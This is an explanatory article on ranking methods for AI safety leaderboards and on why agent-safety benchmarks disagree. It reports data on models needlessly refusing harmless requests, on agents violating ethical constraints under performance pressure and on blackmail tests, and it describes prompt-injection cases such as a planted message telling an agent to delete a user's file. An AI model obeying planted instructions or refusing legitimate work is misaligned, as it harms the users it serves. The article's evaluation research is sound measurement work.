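Pairwise majority is one way to keep a new model from reversing the result between two others, because it compares only two models at a time. Model A beats model B if A does better on more of the criteria.

The drawback is that the results may contradict each other. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
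|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Response length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others by two criteria to one, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

The researchers found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if it had at least one cycle, so cycles are widespread but not necessarily frequent. In a separate test of 198,702 smaller comparisons, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. With nine models and three metrics, the rate fell to 80%.

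### Single-peaked orders

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the number of criteria is odd and the orders are single-peaked. Orders are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each criterion, one model ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. If the line represents model size, for example, the smallest model would rank first on running time, while a large or medium-sized one might rank first on accuracy.

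MMLU's questions on human ageing fit this pattern, with the models in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on response length and GPT-3.5 on running time. On each criterion, models rank lower the farther they are in this order from the top model. Comparing two models at a time by a majority of the criteria gives a consistent ranking, with GPT-4-0613 first and GPT-4-1106 last.

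When three models are placed on such a line, the middle one never comes last on any criterion. In the formal logic example, each of the three models comes last on one criterion, so none of them can be in the middle and the orders are not single-peaked.

To find out how common the pattern is, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gives 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the orders were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They broke ties alphabetically for this figure, and breaking them at random lowered it to about 30%.

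The pattern was most common where the metrics measured almost the same thing. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, differing only in how strictly they matched the answer, the orders were single-peaked throughout in 411 of 415 settings. When the metrics included running time or response length, this fell to 1,015 of 3,071 settings (33%).

Orders are also less often single-peaked when more models are compared. With three metrics, the orders for a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% of the time for nine. Random orders of three models on three metrics would be single-peaked 78% of the time anyway. Public leaderboards often list dozens of models, so few leaderboards are likely to have single-peaked orders unless their criteria nearly duplicate each other.

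Pairwise majority can avoid a cycle even when the single-peaked condition fails. None of the 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, was single-peaked, but pairwise majority still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of them. Gordienko and colleagues did not test any safety benchmarks.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Some leaderboards rank models by head-to-head contests. On Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site ranks the models by a score fitted to the votes.

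A standard way to fit such scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a strength, λ, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

The analyst chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With two models, the strengths are proportional to their wins. With three or more, each model's strength depends on all the results, including those between other models.

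Bradley-Terry's best fit makes each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, a model with a higher fitted strength therefore has more wins in total. Bradley-Terry then ranks the models in the same order as mean win rate, and its ranking can reverse in the same way. In the invented example with five benchmarks, B beats A on two, so the fitted probability that B beats A is 40%. Adding C raises that probability to 58%, although the results between A and B haven't changed.

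Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, recommend the Bradley-Terry model for comparing language systems because a few extreme scores can strongly affect an average. They also warn that adding a system can affect the others, and illustrate this with three test items. System A scores (1, 2, 3) and system B scores (2, 3, 1). B wins on two of the three items, so Bradley-Terry gives it twice A's strength.

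In the paper's example, the scores for the third system, C, should be (3, 1, 2), not the printed (3, 2, 1), which would leave B in front. With the corrected scores, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two items to one. All three systems have three wins and three losses, so their strengths are equal. B loses its lead over A, but the result is a three-way tie rather than a full reversal.

Peyrard and colleagues searched 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue for real systems that behaved like this. They found none in tests with more than ten items, which suggests that the pattern is rare in tests of a realistic size.

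If each model had a single strength that applied against every opponent, adding a model would only add information, and the order would settle with enough contests. The list of models matters when this assumption fails, as it does in the five-benchmark example. There, A beats B more often than not, but B does much better than A against C, and no single set of strengths can fit both results.

### Which safety leaderboards can reverse in this way

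Several of the main safety leaderboards, including HELM Safety and CAIS's dashboard, avoid rank reversal by averaging absolute scores. Kaiyom and colleagues put every HELM Safety score on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so adding models to the original 24 could not by itself have reversed the order of any two already listed. By version 1.17.0, the data for one of the five benchmarks covered 81 models, according to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page.

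Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic-language models that includes a safety test among its seven benchmarks, also uses average scores. HiveTrace, which ranks filters for harmful content, scores each filter by the harmonic mean of the share of safe content it lets through and the share of harmful content it catches. The harmonic mean lowers the score of a filter that does badly on either measure, but the score does not depend on how other filters perform.

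HEIM's nudity ranking is an exception because it uses mean win rate. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) may be another, since it combines a safety benchmark with a "safety arena", and any part of its score that came from head-to-head contests could depend on which models were included. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists more leaderboards, including DecodingTrust, TrustLLM and R-Judge. Before relying on the order of two models on any of these leaderboards, a buyer should check whether the ranking uses absolute scores.

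The problem can also return when readers combine published scores themselves, because averaging ranks is an easy way to deal with different units. Stanford CRFM's leaderboard for long documents, which ranks models by their mean score on five tasks, illustrates this. Four of its models scored as follows.

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | En.MC | En.Sum | MRCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 |
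| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Nova Premier | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.500 |

GPT-4.1 mini has a higher mean score than Gemini 2.0 Flash, whichever other models are on the list. If models are ranked by number of wins instead, Gemini leads by three tasks to two when the list contains only those two models. Adding Palmyra X5 and Nova Premier puts GPT-4.1 mini ahead by nine wins to eight, or nine to eight and a half if a tie counts as half a win, even though both added models have fewer wins than either GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini. With only 100 questions per task, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini are too close for either order to be good evidence of which is better.

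## How a new criterion or a new weight reverses the order

Averaging absolute scores stops new models from changing the order of existing ones, but a new criterion can still change it. A new model usually provides no information about the others, so it should not affect their order. A new criterion tests the existing models further, and if it exposes a serious weakness in the leader, the old order was misleading and the leader should fall. A new weight adds no information about the models, but it may reflect a better judgement of which risks matter.

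### The critical weight

If every benchmark has a fixed scale on which higher means safer, A's lead over B is Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ), without normalisers. A ranks higher if its weighted leads add up to more than its weighted deficits.

Now add a criterion with weight w, and shrink the old weights in proportion so that the total stays at 1. If L is A's lead on the old criteria and D is B's lead on the new one, A's lead becomes

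(1 − w)L − wD

This is zero at the critical weight, w = L/(L + D). Above that weight, B ranks higher. The formula also works for an existing criterion if L is calculated from all the others.

If A dominates B, no set of positive weights can put B ahead. But if B is better than A on even one criterion, B ranks higher once that criterion has enough weight.

Decision analysts have long used calculations like this to test rankings. *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997) covers changes in both weights and scores. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) compares 85 coal sites in 3,570 pairs and calculates the smallest percentage change in each weight that would reverse each pair. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026)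 calculates the range within which each weight can vary without changing the ranking.

### Two models and a third benchmark

Wang and colleagues scored 18 models, including Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which are both now old, on three agent benchmarks. InjecAgent measures resistance to injected instructions, AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. They published only the separate scores, and the averages and critical weights below are calculated from those scores.

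| Model | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety | Average of two | R-Judge balanced accuracy | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.685 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Haiku leads by an average of 0.105 on the first two benchmarks, and DeepSeek leads by 0.34 on R-Judge. The critical weight for R-Judge, at which the two models tie, is therefore 0.105/(0.105 + 0.34), or about 24%. Equal weighting gives R-Judge 33%, which puts DeepSeek ahead.

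Haiku dominates DeepSeek on InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so reweighting those two benchmarks could not have reversed the models' order. Adding a criterion can end dominance between two models, so dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. The 18 models form 153 pairs, and in 63 of them one model dominates the other on InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Adding R-Judge reduces this to 38, so the order of the other 115 pairs depends on the weights.

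All three scores run from 0 to 1, but a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same on each. InjecAgent robustness is the share of readable outputs in which the attack failed. AgentHarm safety is 1 minus the average share of a harmful task's grading criteria that the agent met, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails still counts as safe. R-Judge balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that the model labels correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5.

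Haiku's 0.51 on R-Judge is therefore close to chance. Rescaling R-Judge so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1 doubles DeepSeek's lead to 0.68 and lowers the critical weight from 24% to 13%. A critical weight can be interpreted only alongside the scale used to calculate it.

### Reweighting a published index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, which groups 19 benchmarks under four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The overall scores match an equal-weight average of the four risk scores.

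| Developer | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI on all four risks, so their order is the same under any weights. A small change in the weights reverses the order of xAI and Z.ai. Z.ai moves ahead if the weight of manipulation rises from 25% to just over 28%, or if the weight of cyberattacks falls from 25% to below 23%. Few people could justify a weight of 25% over one of 28%, so the index gives no good reason to prefer either xAI or Z.ai.

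Users of the dashboard can also add a criterion that has nothing to do with a model's behaviour. A slider brings in general capability, on the reasoning that a more capable model can do more damage. Emmerson and colleagues combine the safety score s with a capability score c by multiplication:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The formula for the critical weight is the same as before, except that logarithms of ratios replace differences. Suppose Model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while Model B scores 60 and 30. A is ahead when capability has no weight, and B overtakes it when that weight reaches about 34%. The slider can therefore rank a worse-behaved model higher because that model is less able to do harm. That may be reasonable for someone estimating the total risk of releasing a model, but less so for a buyer who needs a capable model and wants to know which one behaves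 best.

### Needless refusal

A model that refuses every request is useless, but a test of harmful compliance alone would rank it first because its harmful-response rate is zero. The most important criterion to add to such a test is therefore needless refusal (also called over-refusal), the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 19 models, using 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, but the target is a harmless human protein in the first request, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the second, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin in the third. The paper measures how well a model tells dual-use requests from harmless ones by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless requests from its refusal rate on the dual-use ones. Ranking models by this difference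 gives the same order as ranking them by an equal-weight average of the share of dual-use requests they refuse and the share of harmless requests they answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Rank by overall refusal | Rank by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 3 (tied) | 4 |
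| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 7 | 1 |

Kimi falls from first to thirteenth because it refuses almost everything. It scores 13.6 points higher than Grok on dual-use requests but 88.5 points lower on harmless ones, so Grok overtakes it once needless refusal has about 13% of the weight. Sonnet 4.6 stays ahead of Grok until that weight reaches 38%.

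Opus 4.6 dominates Opus 4.7 on these two criteria, because both refuse every dual-use request and 4.6 refuses far fewer harmless ones. Yet 4.7 ranks higher on overall refusal. It also refuses slightly more of the intermediate requests, 96.2% against 91.5%, which could count in its favour if those refusals are right.

It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use requests, since they describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more requests that any model should refuse. When these replace the dual-use requests, Grok remains first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second. The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a biology-AI company with an interest in models that answer biologists' questions. They tested the models through each company's service, so their results reflect any filters in the service as well as the model itself.

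The same trade-off affects *Fortress*, Scale AI's public leaderboard for national-security risks. It ranks models by the harmfulness of their responses and shows the rate of needless refusal beside the ranking. In a table of 26 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, 12.96, and the highest rate of needless refusal, 21.07%. OpenAI's o3, which shares first place, has a risk score of 16.01 and a needless refusal rate of 7.42%. It would overtake Claude once needless refusal had about 18% of the weight, and equal weights would drop Claude to ninth. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard, gives DeepSeek-R1 the highest risk score, 78.05, and the lowest rate of needless refusal, 0.06%.

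A model may not have to refuse harmless requests in order to refuse harmful ones, although these examples might suggest it does. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between needless refusal and harmful compliance across 21 openly downloadable models (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, Airavata did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and giving harmful responses to 11.7% of toxic ones.

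Three of the other models on that benchmark show how little the exact weights can matter.

| Model | Toxic requests with harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Falcon ranks first when only harmful compliance counts, and DeepSeek ranks first when only needless refusal counts. Qwen beats both whenever needless refusal has between about 2% and 98% of the weight, so a buyer who cares about both errors can choose it from these three without settling on a precise weight.

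Needless refusal also helps explain why a risk score has changed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same harmful requests in English and Korean. On requests without local references, 12 of the models had lower risk scores in Korean. But refusals of harmless requests also increased, about doubling in some cases, so part of the apparent gain in safety was general caution. Caution didn't explain all of it, because when the researchers left out refusals, 12 models still gave significantly less harmful responses in Korean.

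### What a weight on refusal implies

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that merging the two kinds of error into one number requires assumptions about how serious each kind of error is and what proportion of requests are unsafe. If a benchmark counts correct decisions, its mix of prompts sets the weights. A benchmark made up mostly of harmless requests therefore favours permissive models, and raising the share of dangerous requests shifts the advantage towards cautious ones.

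An analyst can choose the weight more deliberately by estimating the two costs. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that answering it does k times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. To minimise the expected damage, the analyst should give needless refusal a weight of

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.001k)

When k is 1,000, this is about 50%, and Grok leads the models in Weidener and colleagues' table. Sonnet 4.6 overtakes Grok when k exceeds about 1,600. Kimi overtakes Grok only when k exceeds about 6,500, and it never overtakes Sonnet, because Sonnet does better on both criteria.

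This calculation assumes that refusal rates in use match those in the benchmark and that every dangerous answer does the same damage. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Even so, debating how much worse a dangerous answer is than a needless refusal is easier than debating whether a criterion should be weighted at 38% or 50%.

### The argument over one combined score

The main argument for a combined score is that a buyer has to choose. Anyone who picks Sonnet over Grok based on these two refusal rates implicitly gives needless refusal less than 38% of the weight. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them.

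A single grade is also easier to use. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares its overall grade to star ratings for car safety and for the energy efficiency of buildings. The benchmark's designers wanted a better score to indicate a safer model to companies that build products on AI models. They also wanted users to be able to break the score down, so they did not intend the grade to replace the detailed results.

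The main argument against averaging is that it lets strength on one hazard offset failure on another. Suppose five hazards have equal weight. A model that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth averages 0.80 and ranks above a model that scores 0.75 on all five. If the fifth hazard is help with building weapons, few buyers would accept that result.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that if every criterion has some weight, a weighted average can always rank a model that completely fails on the critical hazard above one that does not. A heavier weight on that hazard makes this less worrying in practice. If the hazard has 90% of the weight, a model that fails on it completely scores at most 0.10, so it can beat only models that also do very badly.

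Averages from real tests can also hide large weaknesses. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored 13 models on conversations involving several mechanisms of harm. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 overall but −0.85 on its weakest mechanisms. The median gap between a model's overall average and its average on its two weakest mechanisms was 0.73 points. Some gap is inevitable because each model's weakest mechanisms were chosen after its results were known, but a drop from a positive score to a clearly negative one matters to a buyer.

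An average across prompts can hide weaknesses in the same way. Emmerson and colleagues let users score each test item by the model's lowest result across several rewordings and simulated situations. This lowered the scores of their 18 models by 14 to 37 points, and because the falls were uneven, it could also change the models' order. Some fall was certain, since the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average.

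Averaging is hardest to justify for hazards that would make a buyer reject a model whatever its other strengths. No fixed set of weights fully captures that preference, because the weighted score keeps rising as the model improves on a hazard, even after it is safe enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore recommends checking minimum requirements first and using a combined score only to rank the systems that meet them.

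## Why different safety benchmarks rank the same models differently

If every benchmark ranked the models in the same order, no positive weighting of the benchmarks could reverse it. Researchers who ran the same models on several agent-safety benchmarks in 2026 found little agreement between the rankings. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences in how the models behave. The rest comes from tests that are too easy, too few models, and possibly one column of results printed with its scale reversed.

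### What the five benchmarks test

Most of the evidence comes from five benchmarks, each of which puts the model in a different situation.

In AgentHarm, the user asks for something plainly harmful. The 110 basic tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud and cybercrime, and each requires the agent to combine two to eight simulated tools. A hand-written rubric for each task, applied with help from a judge model, measures how much of the task the agent completed.

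In AgentDojo, the user's request is innocent and the attack is in the data the agent reads. For example, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event, while a planted message tells the agent to delete a file from the user's cloud drive. The 2024 paper *AgentDojo* introduced the benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. After a test, software checks the simulated environment to see what the agent did. NIST, the US standards agency, has also used AgentDojo and counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

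InjecAgent also hides instructions in data, but its cases are simpler. A fixed rule checks whether the agent called the tool the attacker wanted it to use.

ODCV-Bench gives an agent a performance target that conflicts with an ethical or legal constraint, with no attacker involved. Each of its 40 scenarios has two versions. In one, the agent is explicitly told to achieve the result, and in the other, the only pressure comes from the target. The agent can run commands on an isolated computer, and judge models grade its actions.

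In R-Judge, the model labels 569 records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe and takes no actions itself. A model can score well on F1, the official metric, by labelling everything unsafe, so the comparisons below use other measures.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on every benchmark in this group except R-Judge. For each model, they used 50 AgentHarm tasks, 50 InjecAgent cases, up to 250 AgentDojo cases and 78 to 80 ODCV-Bench runs. The table gives their results as percentages, and a higher number means a less safe model.

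| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
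| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok has the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench but is tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four rankings by calculating Kendall's W for the eleven models with complete results. They left out Llama because access limits kept it from finishing AgentHarm. W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, and they concluded that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would.

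W is based on each model's total rank across the benchmarks. If the rankings agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals bunch together. For n models and m benchmarks,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. T, the correction for ties, is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied models. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, so the W expected by chance with four benchmarks is 0.25 rather than 0.

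### When a test is too easy to rank anyone

InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result because ten of the eleven models tie at zero, which leaves 45 of the 55 pairs unordered. Grok's 2% is one successful attack out of 50, so the whole ranking depends on one response.

Recalculating W from the rounded percentages, with the correction for ties, gives W = 0.19 (p = 0.67). This W is higher than the published figure but still below the average expected by chance, so the ties alone do not change the conclusion.

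A benchmark has a floor or ceiling effect when nearly every model gets the lowest or highest possible score. InjecAgent separated older models well. The 18 that Wang and colleagues compared resisted between 31% and 94% of attacks. A test that most new models pass can still identify an unusually weak one, such as Llama 4 Maverick, but it can't rank the rest.

Two tests can also seem to agree less than they do when many models get perfect scores on one of them. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50 after adjusting for general knowledge. When they averaged the results over three templates, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72.

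### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

The AgentDojo results are harder to explain because in both AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the attacks are instructions planted in the data that tools return. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in InjecAgent, yet the table shows every attack in AgentDojo succeeding against them.

One possible explanation is that Li and colleagues misread AgentDojo's "security" value. They calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus this value, which is correct if security is 1 when the agent resists an attack. If security is 1 when the attack succeeds, their attack success column actually lists the share of attacks resisted, and its ranking of the models is reversed.

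The documentation could lead readers to make this mistake. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes the version of the benchmark in a public library of AI tests. Li and colleagues appear to have used this version, since they name a group of tasks that was added to it. The documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

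An independent test supports the idea of a reversal. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on four groups of AgentDojo tasks. Two of the models also appear in Li and colleagues' table.

| Model | Li and colleagues, as printed | Li and colleagues, reversed | Sakib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 45% | 42% |

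The last column gives the average success rate of attacks placed in tool outputs. None of the 403 attempts against GPT-5.4 succeeded. The reversed figures fit much better, although the set-ups differ because Sakib and colleagues put the malicious text in the output of a tool that the attacker controls.

Given older results, it would also be surprising if a much newer Claude model had fallen for every attack. Inspect Evals reports that attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 8.5% of cases and against GPT-4o in 31.4%. A rate of 100% requires the agent to complete every malicious task without an error, and some of these tasks have several steps, such as collecting the messages from every Slack channel and posting them to a website. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

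Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores are genuine because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They point out that four of the five groups of AgentDojo tasks rank the models in similar orders. This doesn't rule out a reversal, because the groups would agree just as closely if all their rankings were reversed. Llama 4 Maverick's position doesn't show whether the ranking is reversed either, because the model would be near the middle in both cases.

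A reversal is therefore likely but unproven. A few transcripts of GPT-5.4's runs would show whether it obeyed the planted instructions. The main result depends heavily on the answer, as these values of W show.

| Calculation | W | Chance average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Corrected for ties | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Corrected for ties, AgentDojo reversed | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
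| The same, without Grok | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Reversing the column makes the rankings agree moderately and puts Grok last on all four benchmarks instead of first on one. But much of the agreement depends on Grok. Without it, the other models all tie on InjecAgent, which leaves three benchmarks to compare, and their agreement could easily be due to chance.

Leaving out ties, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench rank 30 pairs of models in the same order and 19 in opposite orders. Ten of the 30 agreements involve Grok. Among the other ten models, the benchmarks agree on 20 pairs and disagree on 19, so knowing which of two models did better on AgentHarm is almost no help in predicting which did better on ODCV-Bench. This comparison doesn't use AgentDojo, so that part of Li and colleagues' conclusion holds however AgentDojo is read.

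### Which tests ought to agree

Disagreement between two benchmarks is a problem only if they are meant to measure the same thing. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two ways to check what a test measures. Its results should be similar to those of other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with those of tests of different qualities (discriminant validity).

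AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to planted instructions, so their results should agree (convergent validity). Their disagreement in Li and colleagues' table is therefore a good reason to suspect an error. Disagreement between either of them and ODCV-Bench would not be, because ODCV-Bench tests something different.

Wang and colleagues found the clearest case of convergent validity between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, which uses requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They ranked 19 models on both tests and on a combined score from two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA. To adjust for general knowledge, they removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking predicted. The correlation between what remained of the two safety rankings was 0.72.

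AgentHarm tests agents with tools and the jailbreak test asks for written answers, but both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The jailbreak test had much weaker correlations with InjecAgent (0.21) and with the share of harmless records that models labelled correctly on R-Judge (−0.11). These results are consistent with AgentHarm measuring willingness to help with harm, and InjecAgent and R-Judge measuring something else.

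AgentHarm safety also correlated only weakly (0.13) with a test of whether models resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. It had almost no correlation with needless refusal, so its link with the jailbreak test probably isn't just due to some models refusing everything.

The 0.72 correlation is an uncertain estimate. When Wang and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and filling in favourable scores for them would extend the range below zero.

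Evidence of discriminant validity is weaker still. After the same adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks that most models completed clearly correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But with only 18 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Seven models or eighteen

The number of models tested matters even more when researchers look for a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records labelled correctly. Models that refused more harmful tasks also seemed more likely to mislabel harmless records as unsafe.

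In the larger panel of 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, so the benchmarks showed almost no tendency to rank the models in either the same order or opposite orders.

The original result was not especially unusual. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated rankings of seven models would reach that level about as often by chance, compared with about 10% of the time for 12 models and 3% for 18.

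Even 18 models may provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would, because models from the same developer tend to share training data and methods. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to 0.39.

Other patterns also weakened as more models were added. With nine models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85, which suggested that more knowledgeable models are much better at recognising harmless behaviour. The correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models.

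Adding prompts would not have solved this problem. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the items of each of the three main benchmarks in half and compared the two halves' rankings. After the standard correction for halving the test length, the correlations were at least 0.96. Each benchmark therefore ranks this panel consistently, and sampling error in the prompts is unlikely to explain why the three disagree. The uncertainty is whether other models would show the same pattern.

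Li and colleagues found no evidence that the four rankings agree, but their high p-value does not show that the rankings are independent. Eleven models are enough to reveal strong agreement but not to rule out moderate agreement.

### General capability as a hidden cause

Two benchmarks can also agree because both partly measure general capability, even if they test unrelated kinds of safety. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with general capability and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other in a simple linear model will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

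Benchmarks can also disagree because more capable models score as safer on one and less safe on another. For example, if one safety score has a correlation of 0.7 with capability, another has a correlation of −0.4, and nothing else links the two scores, their correlation with each other will be −0.28.

Ren, Basart and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. They argued that a safety benchmark is of limited use for tracking safety research if its scores rise whenever models become more capable.

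More recent results show that the effect varies between benchmarks and even between measures on the same benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' study, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but only 0.16 with specificity, which is calculated only from the safe records. Spotting danger in a long record evidently requires skills that MMLU also tests, while a model can label harmless records correctly by rarely flagging anything.

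AgentHarm can favour weak models because it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It also had the worst R-Judge specificity, 0.04, so it called 96% of harmless records unsafe. On InjecAgent, it produced a readable response in only 116 of 300 cases. Its high AgentHarm score may therefore reflect failures to complete harmful tasks as well as refusals.

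A model's measured safety can depend heavily on how testers count unreadable responses. Llama 3.1 8B resisted 32% of InjecAgent attacks when Wang and colleagues counted only readable responses. Counting the unreadable ones as safe would raise this to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%. Weaker models produced more unreadable responses, so this choice affects them most.

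Sakib and colleagues provide a more direct example because they limited what agents could do without changing the models. On a set of banking tasks, a filter that withheld tools from three models cut the success rate of attacks to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 65% to 27%. Li and colleagues report that 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they surveyed measure only safety, so those benchmarks can't detect a drop in completed tasks.

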